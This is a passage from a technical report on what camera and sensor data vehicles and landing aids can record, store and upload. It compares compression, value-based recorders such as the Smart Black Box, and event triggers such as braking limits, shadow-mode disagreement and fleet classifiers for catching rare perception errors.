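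The protection has limits, and the signed procedure must state when it lapses. The older European text listed gross negligence and a significant continuing safety concern as reasons. EASA proposed tying these conditions to the EU's law on occurrence reporting, so that pilots would have consistent protection under both systems. After an accident, the recordings become part of the investigation, and the agreement may no longer cover them.

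Pilots can benefit from the data as well. If passengers complain about a hard landing, for instance, the recording can establish what actually happened.

EASA calls trust between management and crews the foundation of a successful programme, but its guidance describes good practice and does not examine why pilots accepted monitoring. There is some sign that the agreements matter in practice. EASA delayed the new standards until 2028 partly because airlines might have to revise those agreements.

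### How far the example applies to cameras

FDM is designed to find unusual flying, which only sometimes indicates unusual surroundings. The pilot who landed on the two-tone runway flew a normal approach, so all 60 of Oehling and Barry's numbers would have been ordinary. The 300-metre error would stand out only if an analyst also included the comparison with satellite positioning, and the analyst would still need the image to find the cause.

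Images take up far more space than flight parameters. Even if an airliner stored 2,000 parameters eight times a second, at two bytes each, it would produce only 32 kilobytes a second. The landing aid's small images, uncompressed and at ten a second, take up almost 8 megabytes a second, about 250 times as much. Oehling and Barry summarised more than a million approaches in a 1.12-gigabyte file, and the landing aid's camera would produce that much data in under two and a half minutes.

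The low recording rates in FDM also limit how precisely analysts can locate an event. EASA gives the example of a recorder that logs the compression of the landing gear only every four seconds. At 150 knots, an aircraft covers about 310 metres in that time, so the analyst can't tell exactly where it touched down. That distance is about as large as the landing aid's error. The engineers of a camera-based system would need to decide how small an error they want to detect before choosing how often to record.

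Data volume also limits what engineers can look for later. Some airborne equipment analyses data during the flight, but EASA still wants operators to recover the complete raw recording afterwards. An analyst who thinks of a new danger can therefore search old flights for it, as long as the airline has kept the files. A fleet that saves only short camera clips loses most of this ability, because its vehicles overwrite the rest of the footage.

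There is no agreed list of parameters for images. Height has a unit and an obvious meaning on every approach, but the brightness of one pixel means little without the rest of the picture. Engineers must first turn the image into quantities they can compare, and those quantities may leave out what is new. Normal operation is also harder to define on a road. Airliners follow written procedures towards a runway, so their approaches look much alike, while two drives down the same street may have little in common.

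An airline's reviewers would struggle with the workload of a large road fleet. If software flagged the fleet's journeys at the same rate as the outlier method flagged flights, two million journeys a day would produce about 240 flags a day, compared with 134 in three years at the airline. But judging an image often takes less expertise than judging a set of flight parameters. Most people could see that the landing aid had put the corners of the runway in the wrong place, though it would take a pilot to judge how dangerous the error was.

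The gatekeeper would be useful to the manufacturer of the landing aid, because a confidential conversation is one of the few ways to find out whether the pilot ignored the display or never looked at it. A car company would find this arrangement harder to copy, because private drivers have no staff association to negotiate for them and the pedestrians in the pictures have not signed any agreement.

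The easiest practice to adopt is counting the flights that are missing from the data. An aircraft with a failed recorder produces no event reports, just like an aircraft that has met nothing unusual. EASA found an airline that could not have worked out its overall coverage from its own figures. The manufacturer of the landing aid could compare the number of approaches flown with the number logged, for each aircraft and each airfield, before drawing conclusions from a month without alarms.

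## How much sensor data can be stored or sent?

Cars have more cameras than the landing aid does, and the cameras take larger images for longer. Suppose a car has eight cameras, each taking 30 images a second with two million pixels and 12 bits per pixel. Together they produce:

8 × 2,000,000 × 12 × 30 = 5.76 billion bits a second, or 720 megabytes a second

That comes to about 2.6 terabytes an hour. Compressing the video fifty to one would reduce this to 52 gigabytes an hour, and a million such cars, each driven for an hour a day, would produce 52 petabytes (52 million gigabytes) a day. If a mobile contract let each car upload one gigabyte a month, the car could send about 69 seconds of compressed video, or 0.06% of the month's driving.

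### Checking the assumptions

*Introducing Flowride® Logger, an Onboard Data Collection Framework for Commercial Automated Vehicles* (Par, Peker and colleagues, 2024) describes the recording system of an automated bus in Stavanger, Norway. The bus's forward camera takes ten images a second at 1440 by 928 pixels and produces 13 megabytes a second, or about one byte per pixel. At the resolution, bit depth and frame rate assumed above, a camera would produce 90 megabytes a second, an eighth of 720.

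Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AdaptAV* that a single full-HD camera produces about 1.4 gigabits (175 megabytes) a second. Their figure is roughly twice as high because they count 24 bits per pixel, as in a finished colour image.

The compression ratio looks a little optimistic. Zhu and colleagues used H.264, a common video format, to compress 286 gigabytes of driving images to 4.2 gigabytes. That is a ratio of 68 to one, but it again starts from 24 bits per pixel. Starting from 12 bits, the ratio is about 34 to one. At that ratio, the car would produce 76 gigabytes an hour and use up the monthly allowance in 47 seconds.

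Eight cameras is a modest number. *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks* (Zhang, Sleder and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 on a Baidu Apollo vehicle and 29 on a Waymo vehicle, as well as lidars, which measure distances with laser pulses. *The Smart Black Box* (Yao and Atkins, 2019) gives a data rate of one gigabyte a second for a whole automated vehicle. That is close to the rate calculated here, but it is weak support because it comes from a 2016 magazine column.

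The Stavanger bus has eight cameras and five lidars. Its recording system takes in only one of the cameras and a thinned-out version of the lidar data, but this still comes to 73 megabytes a second. Six hours of service a day produces 1.6 terabytes, which Par and colleagues consider infeasible to send over the internet. Storing more on board would also be difficult, because the bus's disk can write at most 530 megabytes a second, which is too slow for the raw video from the eight cameras in the example.

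### What the links can carry

Mobile networks send data to a phone or car much faster than they receive data from it. Zhang and colleagues measured commercial 5G networks in the United States and found upload speeds below 10 megabits a second in almost 70% of measurements and below 40 megabits a second in 90%. The example car would need 115 megabits a second to send its compressed video live. The table shows how long it would take to send one hour of each recording at 10 megabits a second.

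| Recording | Data rate | One hour of data | Time to send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 flight parameters, eight times a second | 32 kB/s | 115 MB | 92 seconds |
| The landing aid's images, uncompressed | 7.9 MB/s | 28 GB | 6.3 hours |
| Eight car cameras, compressed fifty to one | 14.4 MB/s | 52 GB | 11.5 hours |
| Data selected for logging on the Stavanger bus | 73 MB/s | 263 GB | 58 hours |
| Eight car cameras, uncompressed | 720 MB/s | 2.6 TB | 24 days |

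A car parked at home could upload its data over a faster connection. At 50 megabits a second, an hour of compressed video would take 2.3 hours to upload, which is possible overnight, but storing it would still cost money.

Aircraft can wait to send their data until they reach the gate. Assuming a wireless link of 100 megabits a second, the flight parameters from a two-hour flight would take about 18 seconds to send. The landing aid's uncompressed images from the whole flight would take 75 minutes, longer than many aircraft spend on the ground between flights. But the landing aid matters only during the approach, and the last five minutes of images would take about three minutes to send.

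Satellite links are much slower. A link with a steady one megabit a second could easily carry the flight parameters live. The landing aid's uncompressed images would need 63 times that capacity, and even compressed fifty to one they would not quite fit. A 40-second clip of uncompressed images would take 42 minutes to send by satellite, compared with 25 seconds at the gate. Light aircraft may have neither link, in which case the owner would have to take the data off on a memory card.

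### Ways to economise, and what each one destroys

Taking two images a second instead of 30 cuts the raw data to a fifteenth. But a car at motorway speed travels about 15 metres between those images, and if it mistakenly follows a ground-off lane marking for two seconds, the recording will contain only four images of it doing so. The saving is smaller for compressed video, because formats such as H.264 mostly store the changes from one image to the next, and those changes grow as the images get further apart.

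Researchers in older driving studies accepted this loss. Yao and Atkins describe an American project that recorded nearly 64,400 hours of driving with four black-and-white cameras, at ten images a second to the front and two a second to the sides. The compressed video took up 17 terabytes, or about 260 megabytes an hour, compared with 52 gigabytes an hour for the example car. They note that people could use such recordings to work out what caused events, but that the quality was too poor for software to recognise and reconstruct the scenes.

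Lossy compression keeps the frame rate and discards fine detail. In *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems* (2022), O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues ran a detector on 50 surveillance videos at five levels of compression. Moderate compression made the files much smaller without harming detection, but heavy compression harmed it, especially in complex scenes with poor light and fast-moving targets. *A Structured Analysis of the Video Degradation Effects* (2021) reports that a pedestrian detector did better on compressed video than on the original, except at the lowest quality level.

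Reducing the data harms the detection of some objects more than others. When Zhang and colleagues compressed images from a car, the detection of pedestrians and motorcycles suffered most. When they made the lidar data coarser, they lost mainly traffic cones and pedestrians. They used only 81 samples, so the exact losses are uncertain, but it makes sense that small objects disappear first. An average over all objects can hide these differences.

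The acceptable amount of compression also depends on what the data is for. *Rethinking Video Storage for AI Training* (2026) reports no statistically significant drop in success for robot-control models trained on video compressed about a hundred to one. Training uses thousands of images, so a detail missing from one of them hardly matters. But an engineer investigating why a car followed a strip of ground asphalt needs the detail in the images of that event, and compression may have removed the faint difference in texture between asphalt and paint in low sun.

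*OASIS* (2026) describes a system that continually adjusts compression to protect the accuracy of the car's perception. It cut the data to a sixth of its original size on average, with less than 1.5% loss of accuracy. But the designers chose the tasks used to measure accuracy, so the method does not guarantee that it will preserve features that matter only to a later investigation.

Engineers can keep a record of far more images if they store an embedding of each one and discard the image itself. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image so that similar scenes get similar lists. An embedding of 512 two-byte numbers takes up about one kilobyte, compared with 60 kilobytes for an image compressed fifty to one. One embedding a second from each of eight cameras would come to 0.9 gigabytes for 30 hours of driving, so a month of embeddings would fit into the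 upload allowance.

Storing an embedding instead of the original image severely limits how the data can be used later. People cannot label an embedding by looking at it, and engineers cannot run a new model on it as they could on the image. After they update the network that computes the embeddings, they generally cannot compare new embeddings with old ones. A list of detected objects is easier to read, but it repeats the detector's mistakes. In the roadworks example, the list would include a lane marking where there was only a ground-off strip.

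Researchers working on remote driving have tried sending a network's intermediate results, which keep more of the scene than a final list of objects. *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents a method for adjusting, as the connection varies, how much of the network runs in the car and how coarsely the numbers are rounded. Its evaluation uses 5G upload speeds from a car driving through Porto. *Case for Vehicle-Edge Collaborative Multi-Sensor Data Fusion for Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) proposes sending results only for the area near the vehicle when the connection is slow, which risks omitting context.

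The Stavanger bus combines a continuous log with short bursts of detail. One program logs every round trip. Another keeps the last 20 seconds of data in a ring buffer and saves them, along with the next 20 seconds, if the safety driver intervenes or some other listed event occurs. The full detail between bursts is lost. A burst at the full 73 megabytes a second would take up 2.9 gigabytes, so ten bursts a day would need 29 gigabytes instead of 1,600.

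The loggers used little computing power. Par and colleagues report that the continuous logger used slightly more than one of the computer's 20 processor cores, and the burst logger about a tenth of a core. They found no missing data on the day they examined. In a separate test, however, the bus's internal network began to lose data once traffic reached 30% of its rated capacity, so the wiring between sensors and recorder can also limit how much data is recorded.

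### The Smart Black Box

When their memory was full, most recorders before 2019 either stopped recording or overwrote the oldest data (first-in-first-out). Neither method depends on what the data contain. Yao and Atkins designed the Smart Black Box to give every image a value and use it to decide how strongly to compress the image and when to delete it.

The value depends on rarity. The system sorts each image into one of five types: normal driving, another car cutting in, hard braking, a conflict (a cut-in that leaves dangerously little space) or a crash. It then calculates:

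value = −log<sub>2</sub>(probability of that type of event)

Yao and Atkins estimated the probabilities from 10,000 simulated drives and rescaled the values so that a crash scores 1. Normal driving makes up 92% of images and scores 0.009. Hard braking (3.5% of images) scores 0.37, and a conflict (0.15%) scores 0.72. The score for a cut-in rises from 0.34 at 100 metres to 0.53 at 30 metres.

The recorder next groups successive images into clips, which last 7.5 seconds on average, and chooses a quality between 0 and 1 for each image. In simplified form, it looks for the quality that minimises:

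storage size at that quality − weight × value × quality

The recorder uses more storage for valuable images and reduces the quality of images with almost no value towards zero, because their value doesn't justify the space. It saves normal images from just before and after an event at higher quality than other normal images, to preserve some context. When the memory is full, the recorder scores each clip by the highest product of value and quality among its images, gives newer clips a small bonus, and deletes the clip with the lowest score.

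Yao and Atkins tested this on a simulated motorway drive of 3 hours and 12 minutes. Compression alone reduced the images from 21.4 gigabytes to 1.78. They then limited the memory to 500 megabytes and compared deletion by value with first-in-first-out, using the same compression for both:

| Type of image | Whole drive | Kept by value | Kept by first-in-first-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 541 | 541 | 113 |
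| Cut-in | 2,955 | 1,182 | 738 |
| Hard braking | 5,865 | 1,599 | 1,719 |
| Normal | 106,230 | 21,135 | 31,207 |

The Smart Black Box saved every conflict but fewer images of hard braking, because it deleted some of those images to make room for more valuable cut-ins. With 1,500 megabytes of storage, it did better on all three types of event.

Yao and Atkins also ran an object detector on the compressed images and compared the results with those from the originals, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.80 for conflicts and 0.47 for normal images. Compressing everything to the same medium quality gave 0.67 and 0.68, and took up about a third more storage. The Smart Black Box therefore preserves images of listed events better than uniform compression does, but preserves everything else worse. This works badly for novel conditions such as the two-tone runway and the ground-off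 lane markings. They are on no such list, so a recorder of this kind would treat them as normal, store them at low quality and delete them early.

The simulation also assumed that the recorder always recognised the type of event. *Smart Black Box 2.0* (Feng, Yao and Atkins, 2021) replaced the fixed rules with learned detectors and used real video. One detector predicts how other road users will move and gives a high score when its predictions are inconsistent. Another estimates which of 16 types of accident the video shows, and rarer types count for more. The test set combined 500 accident clips with 10,000 ordinary ones, for a total of over 100 hours of video. About 0.4% of the images were anomalous.

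The results were much weaker. Normal images shrank from 427 to 65.5 gigabytes, but anomalous images shrank almost as much, from 1.76 to 0.33. The recorder gave anomalies an average quality of 0.58 and normal images 0.51, so it barely distinguished between them. With perfect labels, it would have used only 11 gigabytes for the normal images and 0.73 for the anomalies.

With memory limited to 3.125 gigabytes, the new version kept 1,706 of the 16,768 anomalous images, compared with 962 for first-in-first-out, but it still lost 90% of them. At 25 gigabytes its advantage was smaller, with 8,545 images kept compared with 7,851. Compressing and deleting by value worked as intended, but the value estimates were poor, even for the kinds of accidents the detectors had learned from.

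### Choosing inside the vehicle

Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, criticise recorders that judge each moment by a fixed rule. They propose that a vehicle should keep a compact summary of the data set collected so far, compare it with a description of the data set the engineers want, and value each new image by how much it would narrow the gap between the two. The first hour of driving in snow would then be worth more than the hundredth, whereas a fixed rule for snow would record both. The paper describes a concept, reports no measurements, and leaves open how to test the system in real driving.

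*A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (Bally, Schötz and Limbrunner, 2026) measured whether small computers can decide what to record fast enough. Its framework lets engineers send a vehicle short programs that each look for one kind of situation and can start a recording. On an inexpensive embedded computer, a program that detected rough roads from a motion sensor took 0.87 milliseconds on average to decide. A program that looked for braking in the dark took 43 milliseconds, and one that used a neural network to look for people or bicycles took 192 milliseconds.

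These times matter less for recording than they would for steering, because a ring buffer of several seconds will still hold the images when the decision is made. Memory is a bigger concern, since the neural network used nearly all the computer had. Bally and colleagues replayed stored camera and motion data in the laboratory, without lidar, and did not measure how much storage the programs would save.

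*FrameScope* (Zhu and Yoon, 2025) measures the savings from a system that scores images by how much they are likely to improve the car's model and uploads the top 10% for labelling. For every 6,000 images, it sends 1.5 gigabytes instead of 15.5. After retraining, the model scored 0.494 at detecting cars, compared with 0.552 when it learned from all the images and 0.472 when it learned from a random 10%. Choosing images by score was only slightly better than choosing them at random, and detecting cars is a poor test for rare conditions. The experiments ran on a workstation with restricted memory, not in a car.

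The tenfold saving is also less impressive than it looks because the images, at 2.6 megabytes each, appear to be uncompressed. With ordinary video compression, at the ratio Zhu and colleagues achieved, all 6,000 would take up about 0.23 gigabytes, less than the selected 10% did. The ratio might be lower for these images, which are further apart in time, but compressing all of them could still be a reasonable alternative to selecting a few at full quality.

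### Select before upload, or keep more?

AdaptAV, a system that Zhu and colleagues built, takes the second approach. The car compresses and uploads all its video, and a large model in a data centre selects images for retraining. In their tests, the large model scored 0.45 at detecting people, against 0.17 for the small model that fits in the car. If the small model selected the images, it could easily leave out images of pedestrians it had failed to detect. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a faulty filter at the camera can discard images for long periods.

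Their design assumes that somebody will pay for the upload and storage. Reis and colleagues argue that most driving is repetitive, so much of that money would go on data that adds nothing new. *Are All Data Necessary?* (2025) offers some support for this. It reports limited experiments in which researchers removed up to 40% of a large driving data set without making the resulting model worse. But a car with an allowance of one gigabyte a month has to leave out more than 99.9% of its sensor data, and nobody has shown that this much is redundant.

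The strongest reason to keep more data is that engineers will later have new questions about it. A car company that discovers the problem with ground-off lane markings in October cannot search its summer recordings for it if the cars have already deleted the images, whereas an airline could search its own. Even if the cars kept exactly the images that engineers needed in July, those images may be useless for studying a problem discovered later.

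The company can partly remedy this by sending every car a new search program, like those of Bally and colleagues, and waiting for the condition to happen again. If the condition occurs once in 100,000 hours of driving, a million cars driven for an hour a day will meet it about ten times a day. This doesn't work if the condition was temporary, as roadworks are, or if the fleet is small.

Cars could also store video first and leave the choice of what to upload until later. A one-terabyte disk would hold 19 hours of compressed video from the eight cameras, or nearly three weeks of driving at an hour a day. During that time, engineers could have the cars search their disks and upload only the matching video. The company would need to notice the problem within those weeks, and the compression would already have removed some detail.

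With 200 aircraft each making one approach a day, the landing aid's manufacturer might wait more than a year for a condition that occurs once in 100,000 approaches, so it is important not to lose the first example. It also has far less data to store. Five minutes of images from each approach, compressed fifty to one, would come to about 9 gigabytes a day for the whole fleet, or 3.4 terabytes a year. The manufacturer could therefore keep the compressed images from every approach, with the full-quality images around any large position error, and decide later what to look for.

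## Which events can rules and disagreements between models catch?

The example car can upload about 69 seconds of compressed video a month, and its recording triggers determine which seconds it uploads. The simplest triggers need only measurements of the car's motion. Others need a record of the driver's actions or a second estimate to compare with the model's output.

### Physical rules

A hard-braking trigger needs a motion sensor and an acceleration limit. *IDA Intelligent Data Recording for Automated Driving*, a poster by Wurst, Botsch and Utschick from a German research project, sets limits of 0.6 g for braking or speeding up and 0.7 g for sideways acceleration, where g is the acceleration of a falling object. The limits come from an American study of 100 cars in everyday use. Braking at 0.6 g stops a car from 30 metres a second in about five seconds.

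Some dangerous moments involve no hard braking, so the project also uses time to collision, which in its simplest form is the gap to the object ahead divided by the closing speed. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of two seconds. This simple formula detects the danger late when the car in front starts to brake, because the closing speed is at first close to zero, so Wurst and colleagues include acceleration in the calculation. If both cars are travelling at the same speed, 30 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the time to collision is 3.2 seconds. A separate measure, time headway, is roughly the gap divided by the following car's speed, and it catches tailgating at a steady speed.

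Carmakers use triggers of this kind in customers' cars. Volkswagen Group's *Learning from data* lists the emergency braking assistant, full braking by the driver and sudden evasive manoeuvres as triggers. Škoda's *Volkswagen Group launches initiative for greater road safety* (2026) gives January 2026 as the initiative's planned start in about 40 European countries, for customers who consent. BMW Group keeps short video sequences only after a technical trigger event in a safety-relevant situation, and its cars overwrite the rest.

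Such rules would catch a swerve around a tyre in the road but would miss the drift in the roadworks, because moving a car half a metre sideways in one second takes only about 0.2 g. A limit low enough to catch the drift would also trigger recording on ordinary bends.

Physical rules may also produce fewer recordings as automated driving spreads. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for requested exemptions from vehicle rules, reports 74 to 84% fewer automatic emergency braking events with the company's supervised self-driving system than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. At those rates, a trigger tied to emergency braking would save 16 to 26 clips for every 100 it saved from manual driving. Some of the difference may come from where drivers choose to use the system. The trigger would also miss cases where a car misreads the road but drives smoothly.

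### What the driver does

A takeover trigger uses the state of the automated system and the driver's inputs. It would catch the roadworks drift when the driver pulled the wheel back, and the ring buffer would supply the data from the seconds before. The trigger could require a steering force that lasts half a second. If the required force is too low, hands resting on the wheel will set off a recording.

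In a June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Ashok Elluswamy (2026), who leads Tesla's AI team, gave an example of how such a recording can be used. He showed a clip in which the car came rather close to someone walking a dog at night and the person in the car intervened. Tesla replayed the clip in a simulator with newer driving software, which left the pedestrian more room.

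Many takeovers are unrelated to errors, since drivers also take the wheel to stop for fuel or change their route. A report button gives a clearer signal but needs a longer buffer. If a driver takes 25 seconds to recover from a fright and press the button, a 20-second buffer will already have overwritten the event.

Signals from people also depend on someone noticing a problem. The pilot who landed on the two-tone runway had no reason to press anything if they never looked at the display. Tesla now runs robotaxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas without a human supervisor in the car, so there is no driver to take over.

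Waymo has trained "Critic" models to judge how its driverless cars drive. The models analyse driving logs and pick out interesting or problematic scenarios (Waymo, *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving*, 2025). They can replace an attentive driver only to the extent that they recognise bad driving. Waymo (2026) also uses its critic on simulated driving, and accepts that nobody can find every rare case on the road.

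### Comparing two estimates

In 2021 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described more than 200 triggers his team had developed over four months while building an object-detection data set. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), some looked for inconsistencies between cameras, or between a camera and the radar. Others looked for situations the team expected to be difficult, such as tunnel exits and cars with objects on the roof. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reported that there were 221 triggers, all written by hand.

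Suppose a camera-based network places the car ahead at 60 metres and the radar places it at 40. A trigger could record any difference of more than 20% that lasts half a second, since a stray radar echo usually disappears sooner. This would catch a misjudged distance but not a misread lane marking, because radar doesn't detect paint. Tesla began selling cars without radar because Karpathy's team considered its cameras far more accurate, and those cars can't make this comparison. Rivian, an American maker of electric cars, by contrast plans to add lidar to its cars from late 2026.

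Images from a single camera can be compared over time. If a stop sign appears in one image, vanishes in the next and returns in the third, the detector was almost certainly wrong at least once. Tesla's engineers noticed this flicker around stop signs half hidden by leaves, according to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*. A trigger might record any sign that disappears twice within a second while the car is approaching it. Such a trigger would miss a steady mistake, like the landing aid's when it kept placing the corners on the seam.

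A car could also check its detections against a map, recording whenever the map shows a stop sign and the detector finds none within 30 metres of the junction. In the roadworks, however, the ground-off strips lie where the old white lines were, so a map drawn before the works would match the car's wrong lane position. A trigger based on that map would fire only when the car correctly followed the yellow lines. The clips would show engineers that the road had changed, but they would not contain the error.

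Shadow mode makes the comparison possible while people drive the cars. Reis and colleagues class it with on-board fault diagnosis because both start a recording when behaviour departs from what engineers expect. In Tesla's 2021 project, the new network ran silently in customers' cars while software compared its output with the older network's output, the radar data and the driver's behaviour. The team collected the disagreements, corrected the labels, added data where necessary and retrained the network, going through this cycle seven times.

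James Philbin, who leads Rivian's work on autonomy, described a similar trigger in December 2025. It detects differences between the path a human drove and the path the model predicted, according to a transcript of the event, Coconote's *Rivian Autonomy & AI Roadmap*. Suppose the ground-off strip in the roadworks leaves the yellow line at an angle of two degrees. At 25 metres a second, a predicted path along the strip would be about 1.7 metres from the driver's path after two seconds. A trigger with a limit of one metre would catch this, even though the model never controlled the car.

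A model's path can differ from a human driver's even when both are acceptable. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) showed a car crossing into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Another driver might reasonably have gone through the water, and comparing the two paths would flag a difference even though neither was an error. Sometimes the human is at fault. Philbin said that much of Rivian's driving data shows cars rolling through stop signs, so a model that stopped properly would differ from its drivers at many junctions.

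Tesla also compares its model's predictions with what then happened, according to Elluswamy. This avoids some of the ambiguity. If the model predicted that a van would stay in its lane but the van turned across the road, the next few seconds of data show that the prediction was wrong.

### Setting a limit for the landing aid

An aircraft has better references than a car for judging its position, such as satellite positioning and the airport's radio guidance. The maker can compare the landing aid's position estimate with these, but must first decide how large a difference should start a recording.

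Suppose that two kilometres from the runway, the camera's estimate of distance has a typical error (standard deviation) of 40 metres and the satellite position has one of 5 metres. If the errors are independent, the typical difference between the two is:

√(40² + 5²) = 40.3 metres

A limit of 120 metres is about three times this. If errors are normally distributed, roughly 0.3% of images would exceed it by chance, or one or two of the 600 images in the last minute of an approach. Requiring the difference to last three seconds removes these isolated cases and still catches the 300-metre error. But errors in successive images tend to be similar, so the maker would need to check the limit against recorded approaches.

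The instrument landing system uses a pair of radio beams to mark the correct approach, and its receiver gives an angle instead of a position. For an aircraft on a three-degree glide path, the landing aid's error would make the angle appear to be 2.6 degrees at two kilometres from touchdown and 2.3 degrees at one kilometre. A half-degree limit on the difference would therefore start the recording only about 1.5 kilometres from touchdown. This delay does little harm, because a 30-second ring buffer also keeps roughly the previous kilometre of flight.

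Many small airfields have no such beams. Satellite positioning works almost everywhere, but interference with the signal would fill the memory with clips of ordinary runways. Comparing positions would also miss a mower parked on the runway, as long as the camera still finds the runway's four corners.

### Asking a fleet for more examples

One clip is rarely enough to retrain a model. After noticing the flickering stop signs, Tesla's engineers trained a detector for half-hidden signs on images they already had and sent it to the fleet, which returned tens of thousands of new examples. Karpathy (2025), in *System and method for obtaining training data*, a Tesla patent with a priority date in 2018, describes a method for such requests:

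1. Engineers collect perhaps 100 to 1,000 examples of the condition, along with images that don't show it.
2. They run the images through the same network that the cars use and take the numbers from one of its intermediate layers, for example 1,024 of them.
3. They fit a small classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Scores near 1 mean that the condition is probably present, and scores near −1 that it probably isn't.
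4. They choose a threshold, such as 0.5, and any extra conditions, such as dusk or a particular type of road.
5. They send the classifier to the cars, which upload matching images with details such as place, time and speed.

The classifier needs little extra computation because each car has already computed the 1,024 numbers for its normal work. It adds about a thousand multiplications per image, and at two bytes per weight it would take up two kilobytes. According to the patent, a fleet could start collecting images of something such as cobbled streets within minutes, without any change to the driving software. A car might store 50 to 100 classifiers and run 20 to 40 at a time.

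If several cars report the same thing from one place, the company can instruct every car nearby to upload images, even images with low scores. These are useful because a classifier trained on few examples may fail to recognise an object from a new angle. This would suit temporary sites such as roadworks. The patent describes options but does not show which of them Tesla uses or how well they work. It mentions that aeroplanes could also run such classifiers but gives no details. Philbin said that Rivian's engineers can similarly send new triggers to cars outside the normal schedule of software updates.

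The first step is difficult for a condition that has occurred only once. Two seconds of video of one ground-off strip contain 60 nearly identical images. The company might have to start with a crude rule, such as flagging any steering override in mapped roadworks, and train a classifier on the flagged events. Relying on the existing network is also risky. If the chosen layer represents paint and bright asphalt by almost the same numbers, no set of weights will separate them. The patent allows for using an earlier layer, which may preserve more of the difference.

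Engineers can also search data they already have for more examples. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes Meteor, a system that starts from a failure, proposes a reason for it and tests that reason by searching existing recordings for similar scenes. In Mobileye's example, the proposed reason is that the driving model gives too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the road. Mobileye receives daily uploads from more than eight million vehicles. Searching these uploads is faster than waiting for a condition to recur, but it covers only what the vehicles sent. Mobileye gives no error rates.

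### Triggers written by a language model

An engineer who knows the vehicle's signals is normally needed to turn a request into a working trigger. In *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection*, Reis, Rigoll and colleagues (2026) gave this task to a language model. A person asks in ordinary words for data such as scenes with pedestrians in snow, and the model writes a short configuration in a restricted language.

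In this language, a trigger combines true-or-false tests. One test might check whether a detector finds a person, and another whether there are more than five cars. A trigger can reverse a test, pass the result of one test to the next, and set how many times a second the vehicle evaluates the trigger. Engineers write the code for each type of test in advance, so the language model can only choose and arrange approved parts. Software can reject a configuration that breaks the grammar. The vehicle evaluates each trigger separately and saves the current data when any trigger is true.

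The evaluation used 14 requests and 35 hand-labelled images from a public driving data set. It compared the restricted language with ordinary code written by the same language model, and with a vision-language model that gave a yes-or-no answer for every image.

| Method | Recall | Similarity of two versions written for the same request | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted language | 0.66 | 0.97 | Shortest |
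| Ordinary program code | 0.76 | 0.39 | Intermediate |
| Vision-language model | 0.75 | Not applicable | Longest |

The restricted language therefore missed a third of the images it should have found, compared with a quarter for the other two. The vision-language model had the best combined score for recall and precision (F<sub>1</sub>), at 0.67. With a recall of 0.75, that implies a precision of about 0.6, so roughly four in ten of the images it selected were wrong. It also has to process each image once for every request, which would take a lot of computation in a car with dozens of triggers.

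With only 35 images, these differences are uncertain, and the test does not measure how many false alarms a trigger would cause in a month of driving. The high similarity helps an engineer who has to review the configurations, but two identical configurations can both be wrong. Checking the grammar does not help if the detector behind a test cannot recognise the object.

A person also still has to make the request. When asked in 2021 whether software could create the triggers, Karpathy doubted it, because a person first had to realise that tunnels were a problem. Language models can now do much of the work of translating requests into code. Meteor also proposes its own explanations, but it needs a failure to start from.

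### Fitting the triggers to the upload allowance

A 20-second clip from the example car's eight cameras is 288 megabytes after compression, so a monthly allowance of one gigabyte fits three clips. If the car drives for 30 hours a month and evaluates a trigger every second, it makes 108,000 decisions, of which at most one in 36,000 can lead to an upload.

The company can find a suitable threshold by having cars count events for a few weeks without sending video. Suppose the average car has 12 moments a month with a time to collision below two seconds, four below 1.5 seconds and one below one second. A limit of 1.5 seconds would exceed the allowance of three clips even without other triggers. A limit of one second would leave room for two other clips.

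Tesla's patent suggests that a trigger might save data at most once every 30 minutes. This prevents a car from sending 50 clips of the same traffic jam, but it still allows 60 clips per trigger in 30 hours of driving, or 1,800 for a car with 30 triggers. Some triggers therefore need priority over others. The system in *US 12,394,262 B2* (2025) assigns priorities to triggers and can make an autonomous vehicle stop driving to process important data. Stopping might be acceptable for a robotaxi between passengers, but hardly for a private car.

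For a common condition, the company can send the request to 1% of its cars and save the rest of the allowance. If a fleet of a million cars meets a condition only ten times a day, the company has to send the request to every car and set a low threshold. If each car raises one false alarm a month, the fleet will produce about 33,000 false alarms a day for at most ten real cases. For each alarm, the car could first send a compressed image of 60 kilobytes, which adds up to about two gigabytes a day across the fleet, and keep the clip until a larger model in the data centre has checked the image.

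### When every estimate is wrong in the same way

Comparing two models reveals an error only when they fail differently. Suppose the landing aid's production model and a shadow model each fail on half of all images of two-tone runways. If their failures are independent, exactly one of them is wrong in 50% of the images, and both are wrong in 25%. But if both learned from the same single-coloured runways, they are likely to fail on the same images and put the corners at the same seam. In the extreme case they never disagree, even if more models trained on the same runways are added. Low sun can similarly mislead several cameras and the driver at once.

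Satellite positioning is a good reference for the landing aid because it does not depend on the image. Cars have few independent references for what an object is. For example, a car's detector might label a horse-drawn cart at the roadside as a parked van. The distance is correct, the car passes with plenty of room, and the driver does not intervene. A shadow model trained on the same data gives the same label. None of the triggers fires, although the same mistake could matter a great deal if the next cart pulls out.

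To catch the cart, a trigger would have to detect that the scene is unlike the development data. Wurst and colleagues proposed running a learned measure of novelty alongside their rules. The rules would cover dangerous distances, strong accelerations, differences between the driver and the automated system, conflicting sensors, and listed categories such as weather and light. The learned part would group similar scenarios and look for outliers. In their poster, they work out the distance and acceleration rules and compare several grouping methods on simple test data. They report no results for the learned part on driving scenarios and list grouping techniques among the next steps.

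## Can an on-board detector recognise conditions it has never met?

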